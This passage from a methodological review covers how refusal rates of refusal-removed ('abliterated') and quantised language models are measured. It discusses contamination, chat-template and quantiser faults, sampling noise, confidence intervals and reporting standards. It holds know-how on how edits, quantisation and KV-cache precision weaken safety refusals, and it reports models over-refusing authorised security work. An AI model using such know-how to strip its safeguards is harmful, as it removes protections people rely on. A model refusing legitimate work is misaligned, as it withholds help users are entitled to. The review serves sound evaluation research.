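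In cybersecurity, it is often unclear which of the two rates a prompt should count towards, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines refusals of legitimate defensive requests collected at a real, sanctioned event. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reliably reduce refusals and may have increased them. Hadetskyi and colleagues also regard refusals as an obstacle to authorised security work, yet they label such requests harmful in their test set. Their 7% is therefore a residual refusal rate, although the same refusals would be over-refusals for a customer with permission to do the work.

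### Test prompts that also helped make the edit

Test prompts from a different dataset aren't necessarily held out, because newer public collections often reuse prompts from older ones. Young's contrast and development prompts came from a collection of 520 harmful requests derived from AdvBench, a 2023 benchmark, and 44 of his test prompts matched items in that collection.

To find them, he compared every harmful test prompt with all 520. He flagged a pair if the texts were identical after he had standardised their formatting, or if they scored high enough on both of two similarity measures. The first, the number of words the prompts share divided by the number of different words across both, had to be at least 0.6. The second, which compared the order of the characters, had to be at least 0.8. For example, "write a short poem about the sea" and "write a short story about the sea" share six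 of eight different words, which gives 0.75, and their character similarity is about 0.89, so the check would flag them. It would miss "compose a few verses on the ocean", which shares only two of twelve different words with the first sentence.

| Test set | Prompts | Exact matches | Near matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 11 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 | 1 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 0 | 1 |
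| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious-code requests | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The malicious-code requests have no matches partly because Young excluded items taken from the AdvBench-derived collection before drawing his sample. He also used only 500 of the 520 prompts to make and select the edits, so a few of the 44 matches may be with prompts that did not influence the edits.

The 44 overlapping prompts could have lowered the measured refusal rate by at most one percentage point. The edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 200 of the 972 prompts, or 20.6%. If contamination had made it answer all 44, its rate on the other 928 would be 200/928, or 21.6%. The effect could be larger in a test on a single set. If a model refused 20 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts but none of the 17 overlapping ones, its rate on the remaining 83 would be 24.1%.

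Without the 44 prompts, two of Young's 21 comparisons between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant. One was the Qwen comparison from the previous section, where the refusal rate was 38.0% for the newer model and 42.7% for the older. The other was a similar gap between the Mistral models, 28.5% against 32.8%. Both results had only just passed the significance threshold, and a test with fewer prompts is less sensitive, so the change doesn't show that the overlap had biased them.

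### Test prompts that a model may have trained on

A model's original developer can also contaminate a test by using prompts from public benchmarks, or paraphrases of them, in refusal training. The model would then refuse those prompts more often than equally harmful new ones. Young notes that all four public benchmarks in his test appeared between August 2023 and April 2024, before the oldest of his ten models, so any of the models could have been trained on them. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one, which gave its developer more time to train on the benchmarks.

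If this were the main reason why newer models refuse more, the increase should be largest on the public benchmarks. In Young's unedited models, it was larger on the malicious-code requests in four of the five pairs. Those requests make up 21% of the test prompts but account for 52% of the average increase in the four main pairs. This is evidence against the explanation, but not strong evidence, because models that already refuse most of the public prompts have little room to refuse more.

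The malicious-code collection may have the same problem. Young published it in May 2026, after the release of every model in the study except Qwen3.8-27B, but he compiled it from public collections, so developers could have found the individual prompts earlier. An experimenter could rule out training on the test prompts only by using prompts written from scratch after the model's release.

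## A chat template and a quantiser that altered a comparison

An edited model and its original may come with different chat templates or run at different numerical precision. Part of the gap between their results then comes from these differences and not from the edit. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) describes in useful detail a project that had both problems.

### A task with nothing to refuse

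Fafuła tested how refusal removal affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a set of analysts' reports and a debate transcript, and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. The four models were Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in its original form and in a version with refusal removed. The same publisher made both edited versions. Each model gave five answers per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, which makes 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. All four ran at their published precision, on the same software, and read the same reports.

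The original models did not refuse once in their 10,800 decisions, so both versions answered the same questions, and a difference between them can't come from refusals disappearing. If an original model had declined 30% of the questions, mostly those about troubled companies, while the edited one answered everything, the edited model's forecasts would have looked gloomier overall, even if the two models agreed on every company that both had judged.

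The edited models predicted a rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. Fafuła calls any such difference "pure side effect", which is slightly too strong because a model can hedge without refusing, and the edit may have removed some of that hedging too. But the difference does come from the edited weights, as long as nothing else differed between the two versions.

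### A system prompt printed as a list

In the first run, the edited Gemma also differed from the original in its chat template, since its files included an older version. Fafuła's software sent each message as a structured list of parts, a format that can also carry images. The older template inserted the whole list into the prompt, including the brackets, and wrote each line break as a backslash followed by the letter n.

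Here is an invented system prompt as it should reach the model:

```
You are a gardening assistant.
Answer in one sentence.
```

And here is roughly what the older template would make of it:

```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': 'You are a gardening assistant.\nAnswer in one sentence.'}]
```

A model can usually still interpret such a prompt, so the fault is easy to miss. Only the edited Gemma received the mangled prompt, so the comparison measured the combined effect of the edit and the template.

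Fafuła discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again, with the original model's template and the same edited weights. He had planned to test 20 large companies first and add 40 medium-sized ones only if the first part showed an effect, and he had already applied this rule to data that included the discarded run. The clean run passed the same rule more strongly, with a 14.3-point rise in optimism on the large companies. The mangled prompt may have hidden part of the edit's effect, but he doesn't give the earlier figure, so readers can't tell how much the template changed the result.

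### Two quantisers in one pilot

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a quantiser rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, and the result depends on how far apart the levels are. If they are 0.10 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30, but if they are 0.12 apart, it becomes 0.36. Two quantisers can turn the same weight into different numbers, so a comparison of their outputs would show a difference even if nobody had edited the model.

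Fafuła's earlier pilot had this problem. One 4-bit model was made with the quantiser ModelOpt, in a setting that also rounds the activations, and the other with llmcompressor. The pair also involved a replacement router (the part that decides which sub-networks handle each token) and a locally patched chat template.

The pilot's main claim was that refusal removal eliminates doubt, because low-confidence answers disappeared from the edited model. In the clean runs, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30% after the edit. Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data, since almost no answers fell below the 0.45 he had registered in advance. Part of the pilot's finding held up, because both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to argue against their own decision.

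The answers were also much less stable in the pilot:

| | Answers per question | Questions with at least one dissenting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 | 68% |
| Pilot | 5 | 45% |
| Clean runs, four models | 5 | 5–9% |

The different pilot figures for ten and five answers probably reflect the same instability. If every answer had an 11% chance of going the other way, about 45% of questions would have at least one dissenting answer among five, and about 70% would among ten. The clean runs correspond to a 1 to 2% chance per answer. A report of unstable answers therefore has to state how many answers the experimenter drew for each question.

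Fafuła attributes most of the pilot's instability to a more complex prompt and to the rounding of activations. Since the clean design changed both at once, along with the quantisers and the template, his data can't show how much each contributed. He presents the reversed headline as a case of measuring the quantiser instead of the edit, but the reversal shows only that the pilot was unreliable, not which of its faults was responsible.

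### The audit as a procedure

The audit that caught the template fault needs no special access to the models, and anyone comparing an original with an edited version could repeat it:

1. Compute a hash of every weight file, configuration file, tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) and chat template. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes.
2. Compare the two lists. The edit should have changed some weights, and any other difference needs an explanation.
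3. Put a real request from the study through both templates and compare the resulting texts character by character.
4. Check the number of input tokens that the server logged for each request against the number the intended prompt should have.

The edited Qwen shows why the last two steps matter. Its chat template also differed from the original's, so comparing hashes alone would have suggested a problem. But both templates produced identical text for the study's messages, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week.

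Matching token counts are weaker evidence than matching tokens, because two different prompts can have the same length. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents the release of a Tamil language model, describes a stricter check that compared two programs token by token on 961 texts.

Even a file with a matching hash can give different answers. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) confirmed by hash that its published file was the one evaluated, then re-ran its test on a different type of graphics processor. Of 174 answers in Tajik, 168 were identical. Hardware can matter more when a checker has to rebuild the edit, as it did for some of Young's edits.

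Some settings are not in the model's files. While a model writes, the software keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in a KV cache, and it can quantise this cache as well as the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts with the cache at different precisions. At 8 bits, the rate moved by less than two percentage points in each of six models. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%, with no change to the weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused, but its overall rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% because it also refused some prompts it had previously answered.

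A report therefore has to describe the serving set-up as well as the files. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) lists the precision (8-bit or 16-bit) and the serving software version used for each of its open-weight models. The Gemma models ran on a newer version than the others, so a reader comparing Gemma with Qwen knows that the software differed too.

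### How far precision moves refusal

Fafuła's study measured optimism and confidence, so it can't show how much quantisation changes a refusal rate. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured this directly on three unedited models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One of the tests used 400 adversarially worded requests that had played no part in the study's design. At 16 bits, Llama-3.2-3B fully or partly complied with 45.0% of them. The table shows how this changed in six quantised versions:

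| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Bits per weight | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | −1.3 |
| llama.cpp's Q4_K_M | 5.00 | +2.5 |
| default 4-bit | 4.50 | −10.3 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | −5.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −16.0 |

(Kaya compared the llama.cpp version with a 16-bit version in the same program.)

Three of the versions use exactly 4.50 bits per weight, but their results range over 11 points, so "We ran the model in 4-bit" is an inadequate description. Comparing an original model in the AWQ version with an edited model in the default version could therefore show an 11-point difference that the edit did not cause. This assumes that quantisation affects edited and unedited models in the same way, which Kaya did not test.

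Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Six versions with random or shuffled errors, as large as the real rounding errors, lowered Llama's compliance by only 1.1 points on average. Halving the real error lowered compliance by 5.8 points, and doubling it caused a larger drop than the real error did. The effect depends on the particular pattern of rounding, so nobody can correct for it from the number of bits alone.

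The direction of the effect also varies between models. The 4-bit Llama complied less, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance is not clear evidence of a safety gain. In a different test, where a fixed opening preceded each reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often at 4 bits. The judge model that scored most of these answers was itself a 4-bit model, and its scores showed less harm than Kaya's manual scoring, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

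Quantisation can also change how well a scorer works. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, put the problem into a formula. If π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the scorer catches, and c the share of non-refusals that it labels correctly, the measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Suppose a model refuses 80% of prompts at both precisions and the scorer never counts a non-refusal as a refusal. If the scorer's phrase list catches 90% of the refusals at 16 bits but only 70% at 4 bits, because the compressed model words them differently, the measured rate falls from 72% to 56%. The scorer causes the whole 16-point drop. A scorer with the same error rates at both precisions can understate a real change but can't produce a drop when the refusal rate is unchanged.

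Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters and found that 4-bit quantisation significantly lowered refusal of harmful prompts in four and significantly raised it in none. The largest drop was 18.5 points, and the average across the models was 4.7 points by their improved phrase list and 3.6 by an estimate calibrated on human labels. Their first phrase list had performed worse because it contained only straight apostrophes, while one family of models used curly ones in its refusals.

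They also found that with one common 8-bit method, a model's answers depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantising the model did. For this method, the batch size and prompt order also belong in the report.

### How far a template moves refusal

Clean measurements of template effects on refusal are harder to find. Beyer and colleagues varied the template in their attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they also changed other details. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that models base their safety decisions too heavily on the part of the prompt that the template supplies, which would make refusal sensitive to a faulty template. Removing the template is a poor test because the output can degenerate. *ASCII Attack* (2026) reports this for Gemma 4 31B, where phrase matching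 showed a 52.5-point effect that judge models did not confirm.

Chat templates can also distort comparisons of activations. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined studies that subtract a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained version to see what the training changed. The trained model normally receives prompts in a chat template and the base model receives plain text, so the difference includes the effect of the formatting.

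Nakamura's protocol removes differences unrelated to harm in two steps. First, both models read the same harmful prompts in the same template, and the experimenter takes the difference between their activations. Second, the experimenter repeats this on harmless prompts and subtracts the average difference. For example, if the activations differ by (3, 4) on harmful prompts and by (0, 4) on harmless ones, subtracting the shared (0, 4) leaves (3, 0).

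On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, matching the templates cut the number of directions needed to describe the difference by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The cosine similarity between the main direction and the refusal direction of the 2024 paper stayed between 0.18 and 0.39. Subtracting the harmless prompts raised it to between 0.50 and 0.86. A matched template was therefore necessary for a sound comparison but not sufficient. These figures describe activations, and they don't measure how much a wrong template would change a refusal rate.

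Even with a correct template, researchers using some models must choose how to handle a system prompt. Gemma-2's template has no place for one, so Young put it at the start of the user's message, both when he searched for the edit and when he tested it. Someone checking his result with software that drops the system prompt would test the same weights on different text.

### Are such faults "the rule"?

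Fafuła concludes that faults of this kind are "the rule, not the exception" in studies of community-modified models. His evidence is two faults in one research programme, which examined three pairs of models, including the pilot's, and found problems in two. Even in a random sample, two out of three would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 9 and 99%, and this sample wasn't random. The edited models in the main study came from a single publisher, whose habits could repeat from one release to the next, and the pilot's problems arose partly from a local patch.

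Other projects give some support for a weaker claim. Young's edited copies of Qwen3.5-4B lacked 15 of the original's tensors (blocks of weights) and stored another 48 at lower precision. These differences alone changed the model's predictions. They arose when he exported his own edits, so even a careful experimenter who makes the edited model himself can introduce them. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) tested an edited Qwen model whose publisher had taken 144 matrices from someone else's edited release and inserted them into a quantised file. The study confirmed which matrices had changed but could not check how anyone had computed their values. That isn't a fault, but it means "the edited version" combined the work of several parties.

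Estimating the frequency would require an audit of a random sample of edited models from many publishers, which nobody seems to have done. The audit is worth doing even without that estimate, because hashing the files and comparing a few rendered prompts takes very little work compared with collecting 5,400 decisions a second time.

Outsiders can check only part of Fafuła's own study. He released all 21,600 decisions and the analysis scripts, so anyone can recompute his percentages. But the analysts' reports and debate transcripts come from a private system, and without them nobody else can re-run the models or compare the rendered prompts.

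## The same prompts asked again with other random seeds

Even when the weights, template and precision match, a model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. A report based on one answer per prompt can't show how much the refusal rate would change if the experimenter ran the same prompts again.

### Temperature, sampling seeds and greedy decoding

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

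pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose a model can begin its answer only with a refusal or with compliance, and that at T = 1 the probabilities are 80% and 20%. At T = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at T = 0.3 they become 99% and 1%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software switches to greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest score.

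At temperatures above zero, the software draws each token at random. The sampling seed is the number that starts its random number generator, and the same seed should give the same draws. The search that selects an edit has a separate seed.

The refusal rate under greedy decoding doesn't estimate the rate at other temperatures. If the opening token determines whether the model refuses, a model that gives a refusing token 80% probability and a complying token 20% refuses 80% of the time at T = 1 and always under greedy decoding. If those probabilities were 45% and 55%, it would refuse 45% of the time at T = 1 and never under greedy decoding. A report therefore has to give the temperature, even if the experimenter left it at the software's default.

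### Five seeds at four temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four unedited chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label:

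| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

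The refusal rate is much steadier than these figures suggest. If 10% of the 876 prompts had an even chance of being refused on each run and the rest never changed, the rate would typically move by only about half a point between runs, because most changes would cancel out. In a test with 39 prompts, the same 10% would move it by about 2.5 points.

Unstable verdicts matter more when a report makes claims about individual prompts, for example that an edit removed the refusal on 40 particular requests. Some of those refusals might have disappeared without the edit. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) reports this baseline for multiple-choice questions where declining is the correct response, comparing runs of the same small model with different sampling seeds at a temperature of 0.3. Depending on the model, the share of questions declined in one run but given a stereotyped answer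 in another ranged from less than 1% to 27%. A study of refusal removal could measure the same kind of baseline by running the original model twice with different seeds.

Larsen tested no edited models. The prompts that his models complied with more often were also less stable, which might suggest that removing refusal makes verdicts less stable. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if a model refuses almost everything, any prompt with some compliant answers must have mixed labels.

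### Why greedy answers differ

A sampling seed has no effect on greedy decoding because the software makes no random draws. Larsen's five seeds at T = 0 therefore repeat the same run five times, and he traces the changes in labels to numerical differences and an inconsistent judge.

The numerical differences are the rounding differences mentioned in the first section, which arise when the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100 and four copies of 0.4. If it adds the small numbers to 100 one at a time, each sum of 100.4 rounds back to 100. If it first adds the small numbers together, it gets 1.6, and then 101.6, which rounds to 102. If this sum is the score of one token and another token scores 101, the model's choice of token depends on the order of addition. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the order changes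 the token only when the top two scores are very close.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that on a shared server, other users' requests affect the batch size, which in turn affects the order in which numbers are added. In one test, a large Qwen model answered a harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the fastest such version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

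vLLM, a widely used program for running models, does not guarantee reproducible results by default, for the sake of speed (*Reproducibility*, vLLM documentation). Its reproducible settings work only on the same hardware and vLLM version. Its sampling seed defaults to 0, so someone who repeats a test at T = 1 without changing the seed may get much the same answers each time and mistake this for stability.

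In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five greedy runs on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. When the answers to a prompt are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. It gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of the 154 for Qwen.

At least 9 of the 81 Qwen prompts that changed label at T = 0 did so because of the judge alone, and the true number is probably higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would give mixed labels on about 51, although an estimate from 9 cases is very rough. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably added noise. Reports should state the judge's temperature as well as the model's.

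Results can also be identical across seeds and still depend on the program that runs the model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models in six programs, with greedy decoding, one request at a time, and averaged over twelve seeds. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% on school maths problems in one program and 74.3% in another, with no variation between seeds in either. On JailbreakBench, the choice of program changed another model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points. Repeating a test in one program would not reveal these differences. Pape and colleagues also analysed 35,000 publications and found that few named the program.

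### Combining repeated answers

An experimenter who collects several answers per prompt has to turn them into one refusal rate. The table shows what four rules would report if the model refused every prompt with the same probability and the experimenter collected five answers to each:

| Chance of refusal per answer | Mean of all answers | At least three of five refuse | All five refuse | At least one refuses |
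|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row is the most relevant to refusal removal. An experimenter could report that the same edited model refuses 10%, 1% or 41% of prompts, and "we sampled five answers per prompt" would accurately describe the method in each case. The rules give the same result only if the model either refuses a given prompt every time or answers it every time.

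The mean across seeds estimates how often a user who asks once will get a refusal. Someone who controls the model can keep asking until it answers, so a prompt is blocked for them only if every attempt fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a large gap between these two measures on unedited models. With one greedy answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The choice of measure can also change which of two models looks safer.

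Larsen advises one answer per prompt under greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers on 98.7% of prompts at T = 0 and on 90.3% at T = 1. This advice is reasonable for labelling individual prompts, but for estimating a refusal rate, new prompts usually help more than new answers to old ones. Suppose a model never refuses 80% of prompts and refuses the other 20% half the time, so the true refusal rate is 10%. With 100 prompts and one answer each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is 3.0 points. Five answers each would reduce it to 2.2 points, but 500 prompts with one answer each would reduce it to 1.3.

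### Zero refusals in a small test

A test on a sample of prompts gives only an estimate of the rate on all prompts of that kind, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it may be. The textbook formula for a proportion p measured on n prompts is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the model refuses nothing, p is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the experimenter had proved that the model never refuses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found in simulations that these intervals are too narrow in small tests. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses for its small samples. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

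[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For zero refusals, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or roughly 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Refusals | Prompts | Measured rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| 0 | 39 | 0% | 0–9.0% |
| 7 | 39 | 17.9% | 9.0–32.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0–3.7% |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 1.0–8.5% |
| 0 | 972 | 0% | 0–0.4% |

(The 31% given earlier for zero refusals out of ten comes from another standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval.)

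The rows with 39 prompts come from a 2026 forum post that compared two edited versions of one model. The first refused none of the prompts and the second refused 7 (18%). These results are compatible with true refusal rates of up to 9% for the first and 9% to 33% for the second. The tester also warned that 39 prompts is a small number.

Repeated answers to the same prompts do not enlarge a test the way new prompts do. Suppose a model always refuses 20 of 100 prompts and always answers the rest. Five answers to each prompt give 100 refusals out of 500, and treating these as 500 independent answers gives an interval of 16.7 to 23.7%. The repeats added no information, so the correct interval uses n = 100 and is 13.3 to 28.9%. *evalci* (2026), which documents a software library for comparing evaluations, includes a correction for this mistake.

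### Two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Wang (2025) uses an exam analogy in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier, but if both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap.

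The usual paired test for refusals is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. This is how the two unedited OLMo models in Young's study divide up his 972 prompts, with counts worked out from his published figures:

| | Newer model refuses | Newer model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model refuses** | 790 | 19 |
| **Older model does not refuse** | 27 | 136 |

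The models differ on 46 prompts, split 19 to 27. If neither model refused more readily than the other, each of these prompts would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in 46 tosses. It is 0.30, so the test gives no sign of a real difference. Young's paired interval for the gap between the models runs from −0.6 to +2.2 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a much wider interval, from about −2.5 to +4.1 points.

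The two refusal rates alone are not enough for this test. Suppose model A refuses 10 of 100 prompts and model B refuses 4:

| Both refuse | Only A refuses | Only B refuses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The rates are 10% and 4% in every row, but only the first row is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Similarly, in Young's data for one editing method, the newer Gemma model refused 4.7 percentage points less than the older one, and the newer Mistral model refused 2.9 points less than the older one. After correction for the number of tests, only the smaller Mistral gap was significant (p = 0.014, against 0.093 for Gemma). The Gemma models differed on 366 prompts and the Mistral models on only 74.

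A report should therefore give both counts of disagreements: the prompts that only the first model refused and those that only the second refused. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attached images affect refusal, prints both counts for every comparison so that readers can recompute each test. If one model refuses nothing, readers can work out the counts themselves. This is the case in the forum comparison, where all 7 disagreements must go the same way, which gives p = 0.016. This suggests that the two edited models differ, although each rate is very uncertain. With 0 refusals against 3 in 100, p is 0.25. When one model refuses nothing, the other must refuse at least six prompts for the difference to pass the threshold.

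Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating a single rate, because pairing the models' results on each prompt removes much of the variation between prompts and leaves the variation between answers. Wang estimates that on a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference and by 8 points for a paired one. Pairing the results and averaging several answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. His data are from ability benchmarks, so the gain for refusal may be different.

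### What the interval leaves out

All of these intervals measure only how much the refusal rate would vary if the experimenter drew other prompts of the same kind and kept everything else the same. For Young's edited Qwen2.5-7B, the interval runs from 18.2 to 23.2%. But when he repeated the search for ten of his edits with a different seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval but would not reduce the variation between seeds.

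The choice of scorer has the same effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored such differences became less reliable as the number of prompts grew, because they narrowed around a value that depended on the judge. The answers came from unedited commercial models, and judges may well disagree more about answers from edited ones.

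An interval also does not cover a change to a different kind of prompt. The edited Kimi K2 refused 7% of cybersecurity requests in its makers' test set and 51% in a public one, and no sensible interval around 7% would include 51%. An experimenter can state what the interval covers, for example "95% Wilson interval over 972 prompts, for one edit and one judge".

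## A minimum disclosure list, applied to two public claims

A confidence interval reflects only one source of uncertainty in a refusal rate. Conferences, standards bodies and statisticians have published general rules for reporting experiments with language models, and following them would improve most refusal-removal reports. But these rules don't cover edited models, and an experimenter can follow all of them and still omit a setting that changes the rate by tens of percentage points.

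### What the general rules require

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the 2024 single-direction paper appeared, requires authors to complete a checklist. Its *Main Track Handbook* describes the checklist as concrete communication requirements that draw on the conference's code of ethics. Authors state whether the paper contains what a reader needs to reproduce the main results, gives the test settings and reports error bars. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the cost of repeated runs.

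Authors judge for themselves what a reader needs. Someone who wrote "we steered with a coefficient of 8" could honestly answer "yes" to the question about settings without giving the vector's length, which also determines how strong the steering is.

Model cards have a similar weakness. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses, evaluation data, metrics and limitations. On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a model writes its card, which is often the only documentation for an edited model. The uploader can include every setting discussed so far but doesn't have to include any of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more uniform documentation, and its July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers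 templates for documents of this kind.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a stricter reporting standard for a different subject, tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its designers started from an earlier checklist, added criteria to address shortcomings they kept finding in developers' reports, and revised the result after expert review. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partially satisfies, and 0 otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which criteria are hard to meet.

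The half point would be useful for refusal rates, because stating "we used phrase matching" is better than nothing but much less useful than publishing the phrase list. However, the criteria concern how well a model performs in one field, and they were not designed for reporting changes an experimenter has made to the model.

NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is broader, with practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. By late November, NIST listed no final version among its recent AI updates.

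Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices for evaluators, which are to document protocol settings, quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers object that it treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and used five per task in their own study. They write about AI agents, but repeated runs also matter for refusal tests, because two models with the same refusal rate can differ in how consistently they refuse the same prompts.

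The most recent text of this kind, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly excludes automated refusal testing from its scope, along with tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. NAAIMES is a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, and its text builds on the NIST draft. The text treats refusals mainly as an obstacle, since an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to reword prompts to get fewer of them.

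Two of the network's recommendations would nevertheless transfer well. Evaluators should check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. If they adjust a protocol between runs, they should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For example, an experimenter who tried three phrase lists before choosing one would have to report this.

### Error bars and search budgets

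Statisticians' advice is more precise but covers less of the process. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question, and accounting for groups of related questions. Suppose a test has 200 prompts, made up of 40 requests worded five ways each, and verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error is then √(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 times as large as for 200 unrelated prompts. At a refusal rate of 20%, it rises from 2.8 to 4.9 percentage points.

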